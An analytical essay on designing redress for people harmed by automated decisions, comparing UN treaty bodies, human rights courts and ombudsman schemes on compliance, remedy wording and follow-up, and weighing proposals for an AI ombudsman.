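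Applicants also choose where to complain, so the cases that go to the two UN committees may differ from those that go to the European Court, which issued about nine times as many adverse findings. Some people go to the UN because the court has already turned them away. In *Achabal Puertas v Spain* (2013), for example, the Human Rights Committee accepted a case that the court had dismissed with hardly any explanation.

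How missing information is treated probably matters most. When the committees' reports contained nothing about a finding, von Staden counted it as not carried out. The Human Rights Committee admits it lacks the staff to follow up all its cases, and it suspends cases when neither side has sent news for five years. The table shows the UN rates recalculated without the findings whose outcomes are unknown.

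| Committee and type of harm | Findings | Carried out | Unknown | Rate, all findings | Rate, known outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee, threatened | 27 | 10 | 13 | 37% | 71% |
| Committee against Torture, threatened | 61 | 54 | 2 | 89% | 92% |
| Human Rights Committee, already done | 48 | 4 | 9 | 8% | 10% |
| Committee against Torture, already done | 31 | 8 | 6 | 26% | 32% |

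In cases of threatened harm, the Human Rights Committee had 10 successes, which is 37% of all 27 cases but 71% of the 14 with known outcomes. The true rate could be anywhere from 37%, if all 13 unknown cases went badly, to 85%, if all went well. An outcome may be unknown because the state ignored the committee, or because the complainant got a residence permit and saw no reason to write again.

Missing information does not explain the poor results for harm already done. Even if states had remedied all 15 cases with unknown outcomes, the two committees' combined rate would rise from 15% to only 34%, still below the court's 36%. The count of 12 successes is also generous, because it includes five cases that the Committee against Torture considered only partly resolved.

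The court's figures have a similar weakness, since they count every judgment still under supervision as a failure, including some that were only two years old. The committees' latest assessments date from 2020, which gave states even less time to comply. A designer can reasonably conclude that the court does better on harm already done, but how much better is uncertain.

### Whether Views matter even when states ignore them

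Defenders of the treaty bodies argue that implementation rates don't measure much of the bodies' value. Çalı points out in *UN treaty body views* that Views concern a real person's specific injury, which makes them easier for journalists and campaigners to use than a general country report. Views also resemble judgments, so courts can apply their reasoning to other people's cases. If she is right, findings that the losing side ignores may still do some good.

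Spain provides the best example of an advisory finding gaining legal force. Ángela González Carreño's violent former husband killed their daughter during a visit that the authorities had allowed. In 2014 the UN committee on discrimination against women found that Spain had violated her rights, but the government did not compensate her. In 2018 the Spanish Supreme Court held that the committee's finding was binding in Spain and awarded her €600,000. Lawyers in Kyrgyzstan later cited that judgment in their own courts. They also secured a change to the criminal procedure code so that courts can reopen cases after a finding by the Human Rights Committee. The European Court of Human Rights cited two decisions by the women's committee in *Opuz v Turkey*, an important judgment on domestic violence.

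Such cases show that Views can have wider effects, but not that they often do. Kanetake studied how national courts use the treaty bodies' work, including their general comments and country reports as well as Views. In most of the cases she examined, judges cited it only to confirm a conclusion they had reached on other grounds. Some rejected it outright, as the Czech Constitutional Court did with Views on discrimination between citizens and non-citizens. Exceptions include the Argentine Supreme Court's 2012 decision on legal abortion for rape victims, in which the Human Rights Committee's concerns seem to have been a key factor. Judges who ignore Views don't cite them, so a collection of court decisions is likely to overstate how much Views influence judges.

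Even a law meant to give Views effect may not deliver a remedy. Since 1996, Colombian law has allowed victims to receive compensation when an international human rights body finds in their favour. In July 2015 the Human Rights Committee found Colombia responsible for violations in the disappearance of two men. But a group of ministers had to approve the payment, which in effect let the state decide the case again. According to the Committee, the ministers concluded in 2018 that there was not enough evidence of an enforced disappearance. The families' lawyers challenged this decision, and courts spent years considering which of them should hear the challenge and whether the families should have attempted conciliation first. The lawyers had to file again in August 2023 and were still waiting for a decision that December.

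Schoner tested for a broader effect on how repressive governments treat their people. Her working paper covers 56 states with poor human rights records that accept complaints to the Human Rights Committee. In years when the committee found against a state for abuses such as torture, killings or disappearances, the state's general record on such abuses improved slightly. Filing a complaint made no difference, and neither did a decision in the state's favour. The improvement appeared only when a representative, such as a human rights organisation or a lawyer, had acted for the complainant. Schoner suggests that these representatives embarrass the state by publicising the finding.

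This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The improvement is small, and it loses statistical significance in models that compare each country with itself over time and also control for criticism from other organisations. Those models cover fewer years, so they may have too little data to detect it. Represented complainants may also live in countries where campaigners are becoming more influential anyway, which could explain the improvement, although Schoner controls for the general strength of civil society.

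Çalı concedes that, globally, Views still have no significant, routine impact. Her argument therefore better supports publishing carefully reasoned advisory findings than accepting low implementation rates. If a reviewer of AI complaints publishes a well-reasoned finding that a recruitment tool discriminates against older applicants, a court, an equality body or another employer can use it. But the applicant who complained still has no interview, and other people are unlikely to benefit unless an organisation takes the finding further.

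### Matching the force of a finding to its cost

For AI complaints, the treaty bodies' experience suggests using advisory findings where compliance is cheap and the deployer has not yet done lasting damage. A deployer could be advised to continue a housing payment until someone has checked the income figure, unfreeze an account, or have a person decide an application again. A police force can agree to make no arrest on a facial recognition match until it has checked the suspect's whereabouts. Advice is less likely to produce large payments, a search through thousands of old decisions or the withdrawal of a profitable system. Withdrawal also concerns the future, but deployers resist it because it is expensive.

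To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose a reviewer upholds 100 complaints, of which 70 need a cheap correction and 30 a costly repair. Suppose also that deployers comply at the same rates as the European states in von Staden's comparison, excluding Russia for the repairs. The table uses the UN committees' rates for advisory findings and the European Court's rates for binding rulings.

| Powers of the reviewer | Corrections made (of 70) | Repairs made (of 30) | Total |
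|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on everything | 51 | 8 | 59 |
| Advice on corrections, binding rulings on repairs | 51 | 17 | 68 |
| Binding rulings on everything | 50 | 17 | 67 |

Binding powers over the 30 repairs more than double the number carried out, while binding powers over the 70 corrections do not increase it. The exact figures will not carry over to companies and city offices, because they are not states. The mixed scheme is still attractive, because binding powers have drawbacks. A reviewer who can order large payments needs stricter rules of evidence and some form of appeal, and deployers will send lawyers to hearings when they might otherwise have sent the person who knows the case.

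A scheme can also take a middle course between advice and binding rulings by making compliance the default. Under a rule like Sweden's, a deployer would have to carry out every finding unless it could show exceptional grounds for refusing. A weaker version requires the deployer to consider the finding and give reasons if it rejects it. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, Jamaica's final court of appeal, took this approach in a 2000 case about prisoners sentenced to death, holding that the authorities should consider an international human rights body's report and explain any refusal to follow it. A public body can adopt either rule through legislation or its own regulations, and a company can accept one by contract when it joins the scheme. Colombia's experience suggests that the deployer should not decide whether its grounds for refusing are good enough.

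The scheme also needs a supervisor whose opinion the deployer values. For a bank, this might be the regulator that licenses it. For a software company that sells to public bodies, it might be those bodies. The reviewer can send the supervisor a list of the findings that the deployer has not carried out. An industry association could play a similar role to the Committee of Ministers, because competitors that have paid compensation for their own mistakes have little reason to excuse someone else's. But they may also protect one another, so the list should be public.

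Before giving a reviewer binding powers, the designer should check whether any court can enforce the reviewer's rulings against a foreign company like Clearview AI. A scheme can ask foreign deployers to pay a deposit when they join, or make membership a condition of selling to public bodies, so that a company that ignores a ruling risks losing its deposit or its public-sector customers.

The cost of complying with a finding can also change after the reviewer has issued it. Correcting the tenant's income figure takes an hour, and the city will probably do it on request. If the same fault affected 4,000 other tenants, a recommendation to check every file could cost the city hundreds of thousands of euros, giving it good reason to fix only hers. The reviewer could begin with advice in both cases, but it should be able to make the wider recommendation binding if the city has not started checking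 the files by a set date.

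## Setting up an ombudsman

English councils carry out almost everything their ombudsman recommends, even though the recommendations are not legally binding. States comply less with the Views of UN committees, which are not binding either, and much of the difference comes from how the ombudsman handles a case. Ombudsmen for private firms work differently, and an ombudsman for AI complaints would probably need parts of both models.

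### A public ombudsman who recommends

Parliament set up the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman to investigate complaints about English councils and care providers. Suppose the tenant whose housing support an AI system cut lives in England. She has to complain to the council first, and normally has 12 months from learning of the problem to go to the ombudsman. The ombudsman's staff check whether the law lets them take the case. If she can appeal to a tribunal, as she can over the amount of housing benefit, they usually have to send her there. They can still look at other faults, such as the council taking months to answer her.

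If the case goes ahead, an investigator obtains the council's file and sends both sides a draft decision. If the investigator finds fault, the draft proposes a remedy, perhaps an apology, a few hundred pounds and a fresh assessment. The council usually agrees to the remedy before the investigator closes the case, and then has to prove that it has carried it out. Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman sees 15% increase in number of new complaints registered* reports that the office finished 90% of investigations within 26 weeks in 2024-25.

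If a council refuses to carry out the ombudsman's recommendations, the ombudsman can publish a report, which the council must formally consider. If that fails, the ombudsman can make the council publish a notice in a local newspaper listing the recommendations it has not carried out, but cannot order it to pay.

The ombudsman can find fault with how a council reached a decision, but cannot overturn a decision merely because the complainant disagrees with it. This works for many AI complaints, since using the wrong income figure or ignoring payslips is a fault. It works less well if the council correctly applied a lawful but harsh scoring rule.

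The European Ombudsman does similar work for people with complaints against EU institutions. She first proposes a solution that would satisfy both sides. If the institution rejects it, she can make a formal recommendation, and if that fails she can send a special report to the European Parliament. She can also close a case with suggestions for improvement.

### Binding the firm when the customer accepts

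The Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament created under a 2000 act, handles complaints against British banks, insurers and other financial firms. A customer whose loan application an AI system rejected would complain to the lender first. If that fails, a case handler at the ombudsman service looks at the evidence and tells both sides what the outcome should be. Most cases end there, but either side can ask an ombudsman for a final decision.

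The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, which can go beyond the customer's strict legal rights. If the customer accepts the decision in time, it binds the firm, and a court can enforce it. A customer who rejects it can still sue. Awards can exceed £400,000, far more than most AI complaints would need. The firms it covers also have a regulatory duty to learn from its decisions, and the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) considers this a stronger system than many public ombudsmen have.

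Firms complain that this is one-sided, because they cannot reject a decision or appeal on the merits, and can only ask a court to review whether the ombudsman acted lawfully. A firm of financial advisers took this objection to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared its case inadmissible in 2011. The imbalance exists because a firm can withstand losing one case, while a customer might never complain if doing so risked losing the right to sue.

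### Schemes that an industry pays for

British energy suppliers must belong to an approved redress scheme. A private non-profit company runs theirs, the Energy Ombudsman, and the suppliers pay for it. Much as with the Financial Ombudsman, the customer complains to the supplier first, the scheme decides, and the supplier must comply if the customer accepts. Awards are limited to £10,000.

Industry schemes are quick to set up because members can agree to the rules by contract. They also work across borders, which helps when a court would struggle to enforce a ruling against a foreign AI company. But a company that joins voluntarily can leave when the decisions become expensive. In 2018 Ryanair withdrew from the scheme that handled its British passengers' complaints, during a dispute over compensation for flights cancelled by strikes. Passengers then had to rely on the regulator or the courts.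 Where companies can choose between competing schemes, the schemes also have a reason to please the companies that pay them.

AI deployers should have to join the ombudsman scheme to get something they need, such as a licence or public contracts. A regulator should approve the scheme and check samples of its decisions.

### Appointment, money and powers

| | Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | European Ombudsman | Financial Ombudsman Service | Energy Ombudsman |
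|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Crown, on the government's advice | European Parliament, by election | The financial regulator appoints the board, which appoints the ombudsmen | The company that runs it, with the energy regulator approving the scheme |
| Who pays | Central government | EU budget | Financial firms, through a levy and case fees | Energy suppliers |
| Documents | Can compel anyone with relevant information | EU institutions must supply them | Can compel the parties to the complaint | Suppliers must supply them under the scheme's rules |
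| Inquiries without a complaint | No, but can extend a case to other people affected | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of a finding | Recommendation | Recommendation | Binds the firm if the customer accepts | Binds the supplier if the customer accepts |

An ombudsman's funder should not be able to punish it for unwelcome decisions. Central government funds the office that investigates councils, so a council that dislikes a decision cannot cut the office's budget. A city that set up its own AI ombudsman would lack that protection unless it fixed the budget and the ombudsman's term several years ahead. A levy on private deployers spreads the cost, and a fee for each case encourages them to settle. If the fee is higher than the amount in dispute, though, deployers may settle even complaints that deserve to fail.

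The power to demand documents matters more for complaints about AI than for most others, and an AI ombudsman needs to be able to demand them from anyone who holds them. The English local ombudsman can already demand information this widely, including from the company that supplied a council's software. The Financial Ombudsman's statutory power covers only the parties, so a lender could say that the scoring company holds the explanation.

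An ombudsman that cannot open its own inquiries depends on people noticing that something went wrong, and people harmed by AI systems often do not notice. The European Ombudsman has used her power to open inquiries to examine how 15 EU agencies handle staff who leave for private companies, a problem that may give nobody a personal reason to complain. Public ombudsmen in Wales and Northern Ireland can also open investigations on their own initiative, and the Ombudsman Association (2026), which represents ombudsman schemes, wants public ombudsmen across the UK to have this power. It would let an ombudsman investigate whether a recruitment tool rejects older applicants before any of them suspects it.

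The objection to unprompted inquiries is that they take staff away from people waiting for an answer and may lead an ombudsman to pursue causes instead of complaints. A separate budget for a few such inquiries a year would limit both problems.

### What the compliance figures count

The ombudsman for English councils received 27,625 complaints in 2025-26. Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation "once-in-a-generation" chance to fix public services* reports that the office decided 22,006 complaints that year, investigated 4,335 and upheld 3,707. The office therefore upheld 86% of the complaints it investigated but only 17% of those it decided. The compliance rate leaves out the other 83%, some of which may have been good cases that the office could not take.

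| Office and period | Published rate | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, 2025-26 | 99.9% | Recommendations that authorities acted on | More than 750 actions were late |
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, 2024-25 | 99.7% | Remedies delivered to the ombudsman's satisfaction | Lateness; 10 agreed remedies failed the test |
| European Ombudsman, cases closed in 2024 | 72% overall; 89% for solutions, 78% for suggestions | Positive replies to proposals | Whether the institution did what it promised |
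| New South Wales Ombudsman, 2024-25 | 98% | Recommendations accepted, among those that got a response | Recommendations without a response, and delivery |

The 2025-26 figures for councils come from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*, and the 99.7% comes from its *Children's complaints still dominate Ombudsman casework in 2024-25* (2025). Ten failures at that rate imply between 2,900 and 4,000 remedies, which is enough for the percentage to be meaningful.

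Councils are much less punctual, delivering 20.8% of remedies late in 2023-24. Nearly 60% of the authorities that had to provide a remedy were late at least once, according to Local Government Lawyer's *More than one in five remedies recommended by Ombudsman being implemented "later than agreed"*. A remedy that arrives six months late may be worth much less to a family in temporary housing than one that arrives on time, but both count as compliance.

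The EU figures are weaker evidence because the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* counts a proposal as accepted if it received a positive reply. Institutions have up to six months to respond to suggestions, so the rate covers cases closed in 2024. The overall rate of 72% also includes formal recommendations. If solutions reached 89% and suggestions 78%, institutions must have accepted fewer than 72% of recommendations, which are the cases where the ombudsman most needs the institution to listen.

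The NSW Ombudsman, which oversees public bodies in the Australian state of New South Wales, leaves out recommendations that received no response, while the UN comparison counted them as failures.

### Why councils comply more often than states

Counting methods explain only part of the gap with the UN committees, because the English ombudsman checks delivery itself and still reports rates above 99%.

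Agreement probably matters most. A council sees the proposed remedy while the case is open, can object if it would not work, and usually accepts it before the final decision. The 99.9% therefore largely measures whether councils do what they agreed to do. A UN committee writes its remedy without negotiating, and the government decides afterwards whether to accept any of it. The European figures fit this explanation, since institutions accepted negotiated solutions more readily than formal recommendations, but the cases that reach a recommendation are also the hardest. An AI ombudsman can copy the practice in full, provided staff do not weaken a remedy just to get agreement. The complainant should see the draft too, and the office should publish how often agreed remedies fell short of what its investigator first proposed.

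Most of the remedies ombudsmen recommend are also cheap. A council spends less by apologising and paying £300 than by disputing the recommendation, just as it cost European states less to cancel deportations on UN advice than to contest it. An AI ombudsman would have the same advantage in complaints about a single wrong record, which would cost little to correct.

The average English council also deals with the ombudsman dozens of times a year, so it has reason to keep the office's trust, and its staff learn what the investigators expect. The ombudsman publishes results for each council, which local journalists and opposition councillors can use. A state that hears from a UN committee once in five years feels no such pressure from repeated contact or local scrutiny. A large bank or welfare agency would deal with an AI ombudsman often, but a small employer that rents a recruitment tool might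 do so only once. The ombudsman could therefore group complaints by provider as well as by deployer. The same provider might then be named in 60 cases against 60 different employers, which would give it a reason to protect its reputation.

Parliaments back some of these offices, though the effect is easy to overrate. The European Parliament elects the European Ombudsman and can question the Commission when it refuses to follow a recommendation. In Britain, a House of Commons committee oversees the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments and the health service in England. Where the ombudsman handles complaints against a private deployer, a regulator could take the parliament's role.

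English judges have held that a council must accept the local ombudsman's findings of fault unless it persuades a court to overturn them. The council can still refuse the recommended remedy. A government department, by contrast, can reject the parliamentary ombudsman's findings if it has good reasons. A law setting up an AI ombudsman could give its findings the same status as the local ombudsman's without making its remedies binding.

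Nobody has measured these causes separately, so copying one or two of them may not reproduce the result. The same advisory method has also failed badly when an institution had a strong reason to refuse.

### Two refusals

In September 2023 the social media platform X gave the European Commission a report assessing the risks its service creates, as the Digital Services Act requires. Two weeks later a journalist asked the Commission for the report. The Commission refused, and upheld its refusal in June 2024 because it said disclosure could harm X's commercial interests and an investigation into the company. It relied on a general presumption of secrecy and did not assess the report passage by passage.

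The journalist complained in September 2024, and the Commission gave the ombudsman a copy of the withheld report so her staff could read it. In November 2024 she told the Commission that the presumption was unreasonable because the act requires platforms to publish these reports anyway, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026). X then published a redacted version. In November 2025 she recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, including the redacted passages, and release as much as possible.

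The Commission rejected this too. It argued that the reports belong to its confidential case files, that releasing them might provoke legal challenges, and that a wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance was a private interest. The ombudsman replied that platforms cannot expect secrecy for documents they must publish, and that the risks concern society as a whole. On 7 May 2026 she confirmed her finding of maladministration and closed the case, more than two and a half years after the journalist first asked.

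The ombudsman had the better argument, particularly on the public interest, but accepting her reasoning would have affected every similar document request during the Commission's platform investigations.

In March 2024 the British parliamentary ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to write to women born in the 1950s about the rise in their state pension age. It recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each and, doubting that the department would pay, asked Parliament to step in. The government apologised in December 2024 but refused compensation. After a legal challenge uncovered a 2007 study that ministers had not seen, the government agreed to reconsider.

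On 29 January 2026 the work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, announced the same result in *Government response to Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's (PHSO) Investigation*. He argued that most of the women already knew about the change, and that most would not have read and remembered an earlier letter. A flat payment to everyone would cost up to £10.3 billion and go mainly to people who had suffered no injustice, and it would be impractical to check what millions of women knew years ago.

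Few people can prove what they would have done after reading a letter they never received. But the department's own delay created this difficulty, and its argument would excuse almost any failure to inform people if enough of them were affected. Where an AI system made the mistake, good logs would weaken this defence, because the deployer could identify each wrong decision without relying on anyone's memory.

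The ombudsman, Paula Sussex, wrote to a parliamentary committee that her office "does not have powers to compel the Government to act on our recommendations". Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026) records that she also criticised the department for not talking to her office before the announcement. She called such refusals rare and left it to Parliament to judge the response. In October 2026 a minister asked another question about compensation simply referred back to the January decision, according to UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026).

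The refusal barely affects the ombudsman's compliance rate. Westminster Brief's *State Pension Age Changes* reproduces a Commons exchange in which an MP cited 99% compliance with the same ombudsman's recommendations. That rate counts a refusal that affects about 3.5 million women the same as a refusal to pay £100. An AI ombudsman should therefore publish its compliance rate together with the number of people each refused recommendation would have helped.

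### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in 2022 that regulators appoint an ombudsman to investigate complaints about AI and monitor problems with it. They also wanted people harmed by an AI system to be able to complain to the agency overseeing it or take legal action, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022).

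The most developed proposal comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), it suggested that the government pilot an ombudsman for sectors with no formal complaint mechanism. The office would give people a single point of contact, help resolve their complaints, refer those it could not resolve to the right regulator, and tell the government what kinds of harm people were reporting. It would work with the existing sector ombudsmen and regulators, which have specialist knowledge. The institute pointed out that businesses were getting an advisory service on AI rules while people harmed by AI were getting nothing similar.

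Its proposal would give the office a mandate to represent the individual, but an ombudsman who takes the complainant's side cannot credibly judge the case. Deployers would also be less willing to share files or agree remedies, and the English local ombudsman gets its results through that kind of cooperation. Advising complainants and investigating their cases should be done by different organisations, or at least by different staff.

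Other proposals give the office different powers:

- In Russia, Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of the lower house of parliament, proposed a commissioner who would consider complaints about AI decisions, analyse errors and help settle disputes before they reach court, as www1.ru (2026) reports.
- A New York City bill of May 2026 would create an office in the consumer protection department to answer complaints about AI that breaks consumer law and recommend enforcement. It was before a committee when the NYC Council (2026) published its summary.
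- CHOICE, an Australian consumer group, supports a digital ombudsman who could decide complaints about online harm, including harm by AI systems, alongside an AI commissioner who would enforce the law.

The New York office would be closer to a regulator's complaints desk than to an ombudsman. It would respond to people, but only about breaches of consumer law, and its recommendations would be about enforcement. The Australian proposal is closest to the Financial Ombudsman, because the office would decide complaints itself instead of passing them on.

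### Leaving AI cases to the existing ombudsmen

The main objection to all of these is that ombudsmen already exist for many of the decisions. Someone refused a loan wants the loan, and the Financial Ombudsman knows what counts as fair lending. The NSW Ombudsman's *NSW Submission to Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2023) argues that existing law and standards of good administration should and will govern automated decisions by public bodies, though it concedes that how they apply is not certain in every case. For example, a council is at fault for disregarding relevant evidence whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

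Existing offices have begun to take such cases. The European Ombudsman has suggested ways to keep the Commission accountable when it uses AI in decisions (*Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission's use of AI*). In 2025 she opened an inquiry into how the Commission oversees the drafting of technical standards for AI, after a civil society organisation complained that the standards bodies do not publish the names of participants or the minutes of their meetings.

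A separate AI ombudsman would also have to decide which complaints it can take, and complainants often cannot know whether an AI system was involved. If two people are turned down for the same job, one by a tired recruiter and the other by software, it is hard to explain why only the second can complain to the ombudsman.

Supporters reply that the existing offices leave gaps. No British ombudsman covers private recruitment, for example, so a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination normally has to go to an employment tribunal. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI but none is dedicated to it. Sending every complaint to the data protection regulator would not help much, since it received more than 42,000 last year. Davies, in *The ICO is swamped*, raises the possibility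 of a separate data protection ombudsman.

Supporters can also argue that few sector ombudsmen will see enough AI cases to justify hiring someone who can test a model. This is a good reason to share technical staff, but a weaker one for moving the cases to a separate AI ombudsman. A complaint against a lender still needs someone who understands lending, and a shared specialist can answer a specific question about the model without deciding the complaint.

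The objection is right about sectors that already have a competent ombudsman, and the Ada Lovelace Institute largely accepts it, since its proposal concentrates on the others. The financial ombudsman could keep complaints about loans, and the local government ombudsman could keep those about council decisions. The new office would run a common entry point, lend technical staff to the other ombudsmen and decide complaints only where no ombudsman covers the deployer. There it should accept complaints about any significant decision of the relevant kind, such as a rejected job application, so that nobody has to prove that AI was involved. It would then also receive complaints that don't involve AI, and a government that cannot afford to handle them could begin with larger employers.

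A pilot could test whether enough people lack an ombudsman to justify a permanent office. If most people who contacted the common entry point already had an ombudsman, the government could keep only the entry point and the technical staff.

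## Writing remedies and checking that they are delivered

When an independent reviewer upholds a complaint, it has to tell the deployer what to do, precisely enough that someone can later check whether the deployer did it. The UN Human Rights Committee has followed up its own findings since 1990 and publishes the results, including the failures, so its records are a good guide to how wording and checking can go wrong.

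### Naming the amount

Governments readily pay compensation after judgments of regional human rights courts, but it is the remedy they provide least often after Views, the decisions UN committees issue on individual complaints. This is probably because most of the committees rarely name a sum, as Ullmann suggests on OpenGlobalRights. The Human Rights Committee's standard wording asks for "adequate compensation" and generally leaves the state to decide what is adequate, according to *Examining the Implementation of Treaty Body Views through Selected Examples*, a paper by Christner, Raximova and Casas (2025) for the International Commission of Jurists.

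The UN Human Rights Committee's April 2025 follow-up report fits this pattern. In seven of its ten cases, the committee had asked for adequate compensation without giving a figure. It judged the response on compensation unsatisfactory in six of these, and in the seventh it found that Turkmenistan had rejected the recommendation altogether.

But the missing figure seems to have been a main obstacle in only one of the seven, a Colombian case in which ministers accepted that they owed money and the family then had to ask a court to set the amount. New Zealand hesitated because its law gives no right to compensation for a judge's mistake. Greece thought it had already done enough, and Turkmenistan's Supreme Court maintained that the complainant's conviction was correct. A named sum would probably not have persuaded any of these three. The regional courts also issue binding judgments, so naming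 a sum may not explain their better record on compensation.

A reviewer should name a specific remedy, because doing so takes little effort and removes an excuse for not providing one. The CCPR Centre's *Joint Submission to the Human Rights Committee* (2016), written with other organisations that work on victims' cases, describes a government that asked the committee for more guidance on the remedies it expected. In another case, a ministerial committee did not recommend compensation because the Human Rights Committee had not specified a remedy.

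### Testing whether wording matters

Researchers disagree about how to study why states carry out some findings and not others. Vera Shikhelman studied this using data from the Human Rights Committee's follow-up procedure. Ullmann and von Staden (2020), in *Challenges and Pitfalls in Research on Compliance*, called her article a valuable first step but thought weaknesses in its theory and method made the results less reliable. She had taken her hypotheses from research on international law and binding judgments, which may not apply to the Committee's non-binding Views. Ullmann and von Staden also saw problems in the follow-up data, and argued that the analysis should account for how long each state had had to comply.

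Older remedies have had more time to be carried out, so simple compliance rates can mislead. Suppose that states carry out 10% of their outstanding remedies every year, however the committee words them. They will have carried out 19% after two years and 65% after ten. If the committee began naming sums two years ago, comparing remedies from that year with those from ten years ago would make naming a sum appear to reduce compliance. Ullmann and von Staden recommend survival analysis, which estimates how likely a state is to comply in a given period if it has not already done so.

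Shikhelman's rejoinder to Ullmann and von Staden, *Implementing Decisions of International Human Rights Institutions* on EJIL: Talk!, begins by acknowledging how hard it is to evaluate institutions. In their later dataset, Ullmann and von Staden found that implementation depends critically on features of the decision itself. This is a reason to word findings carefully, but it does not prove that any particular wording works. A reviewer of AI complaints could test whether a wording works on its own cases, if it compares findings of the same age.

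### Vague and specific remedies for an AI decision

The examples below concern a job applicant rejected by screening software and the tenant whose city cut their housing support by €300 a month after its AI system used the wrong income figure.

| Vague remedy | What the deployer could do and still claim to have complied | Specific remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsider the job application | Run it through the same software again | By 15 March, a recruiter who has not seen the software's ranking assesses the application, and invites the applicant to an interview if she meets the published criteria |
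| Pay the tenant adequate compensation | Offer €50 | By 1 March, pay €1,540, made up of five months' arrears at €300 and a €40 late-rent charge |
| Correct the tenant's data | Change one database and leave the wrong figure in another | By 1 March, replace the income figure in the housing file and in every copy the provider holds, and send the tenant a printout of both |
| Prevent similar errors | Email staff a reminder | By 30 June, find every decision since January that took income from the same source, correct the wrong ones and report how many changed |

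A remedy that asks an organisation to "reconsider" a decision needs particularly careful wording. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee asked Sweden to review the claims of a family facing deportation to Albania, and not to deport them in the meantime. The Swedish Migration Agency reviewed the claims, rejected them again in January 2023 and told the family to leave immediately. The committee gave Sweden the top grade on both requests. A fresh review is a reasonable remedy when the body ordering it doesn't know what the right decision would have been, but the order should specify what has to be different the second time.

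Specific wording can also cause trouble, because a deployer may treat a list of remedies as complete and refuse anything not on it. After the committee asked Ecuador in 2016 to make "full reparation" to two people whose assets the state had seized, the government similarly argued that the committee had never asked for the assets back. The complainants replied that full reparation had to include them. Ecuadorian courts ordered their return in 2022, and the government challenged that decision in the Constitutional Court. In late 2024 the committee closed the case as partly satisfactory, explaining that its Views had dealt only with the complainants' right to contest the seizure in court. Saying so in 2016 might have avoided much of the dispute. For AI complaints, a list of specific measures can end with a general one, such as compensating the tenant for any further loss that they prove within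 three months.

A remedy may also affect other people. By the time the Ecuadorian courts ruled, the government had given some of the seized land to farming families, who would have lost their homes and livelihoods if the land had been returned. AI complaints raise the same problem on a smaller scale when an employer has already filled the job or a city has let the flat to someone else. The reviewer should then ask for the next vacancy or a payment instead.

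A reviewer who cannot put a figure on a loss can at least set out how to calculate it. The CCPR Centre and its partners suggested that the Human Rights Committee specify which kinds of damage count, and that the state pay for an assessment by a medical expert chosen by both sides. For the job applicant, a reviewer could multiply the extra pay the job would have brought her by her chance of being hired. If she was one of five equally qualified applicants and the job would have paid €6,000 more over the year, that comes to €1,200.

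Technical remedies should usually specify the result and leave the method to the deployer. A city that only rents a model may be unable to retrain it, and retraining might not fix the fault. If the order instead says that the system must no longer override payslips, the city can change the software, ask the provider to change it, or have staff check the cases by hand. Sending both sides a draft, as the English local government ombudsman does, would also reveal most of the remedies that cannot be carried out before they become final.

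### How the Human Rights Committee follows up

The committee asks the state to report within 180 days on what it has done. UN staff forward the reply to the complainant, who can comment, and the two sides may exchange further letters. One committee member, the special rapporteur for follow-up, manages the cases. The committee then grades each remedy separately.

| Grade | Meaning | Example from the April 2025 report |
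|---|---|---|
| A | Largely satisfactory | Sweden reviewed the claims of the family facing deportation to Albania |
| B | Partly satisfactory | Greece improved its rules on conscientious objection, but civilian service still lasted 15 months against 12 in the army |
| C | Not satisfactory | New Zealand had not compensated a man for wrongful detention |
| D | No reply after reminders | None |
| E | The state acted against the recommendation or rejected it | Turkmenistan did not clear a conscientious objector's criminal record |

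The committee can then suspend the case, close it with a note on how satisfactory the outcome was, or continue the dialogue, sometimes by asking to meet the government's representatives.

Separate grades are useful because states often carry out some remedies and not others. Ukraine received an A for preventing similar violations because it had changed its law to let courts shorten life sentences. But it received a C for reviewing the sentence of the prisoner who had complained, and another C for compensating him. A single overall grade would have hidden either the reform or its failure to help him.

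Since 2017 the committee has given no grade for publishing its Views. It grades measures to prevent a repeat only if it requested them in the Views. A reviewer that copies this rule has to write such measures into its finding, or nobody will check them.

The case of Múnera López, a murdered Colombian trade unionist, shows how slow the procedure can be. In March 2020 the committee asked Colombia to investigate the killing properly, inform his family of the results, pay them adequate compensation including legal expenses, and prevent similar violations. Colombia replied in December 2020 and March 2021, reporting that prosecutors had found no evidence that justified pursuing other perpetrators and that compensation was under way. UN staff did not forward these replies to the family's lawyers until April and November 2022. The lawyers answered that the government had done little and that the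 foreign ministry had dismissed their proposals for other forms of redress without discussion.

The committee graded the case in late 2024, more than four and a half years after its Views. It gave Colombia a C on all seven items and kept the dialogue open. Three of the seven, including psychological rehabilitation, are missing from the summary of the remedy in the committee's own report. Colombia could fairly object to a bad grade for something nobody had clearly asked it to do. A reviewer can avoid this problem by copying the items on its follow-up form from the numbered remedies in the finding.

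In a Swedish case that ended much better, the committee had asked Sweden to re-examine the asylum claim of a man facing deportation to Burundi. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts Report on Follow-Up to Views*, the Migration Agency granted him refugee protection in December 2023, with a residence permit and a travel document. Sweden's action was easy to verify, and the man told the committee he thought Sweden had complied. The committee closed the case as satisfactory in March 2026.

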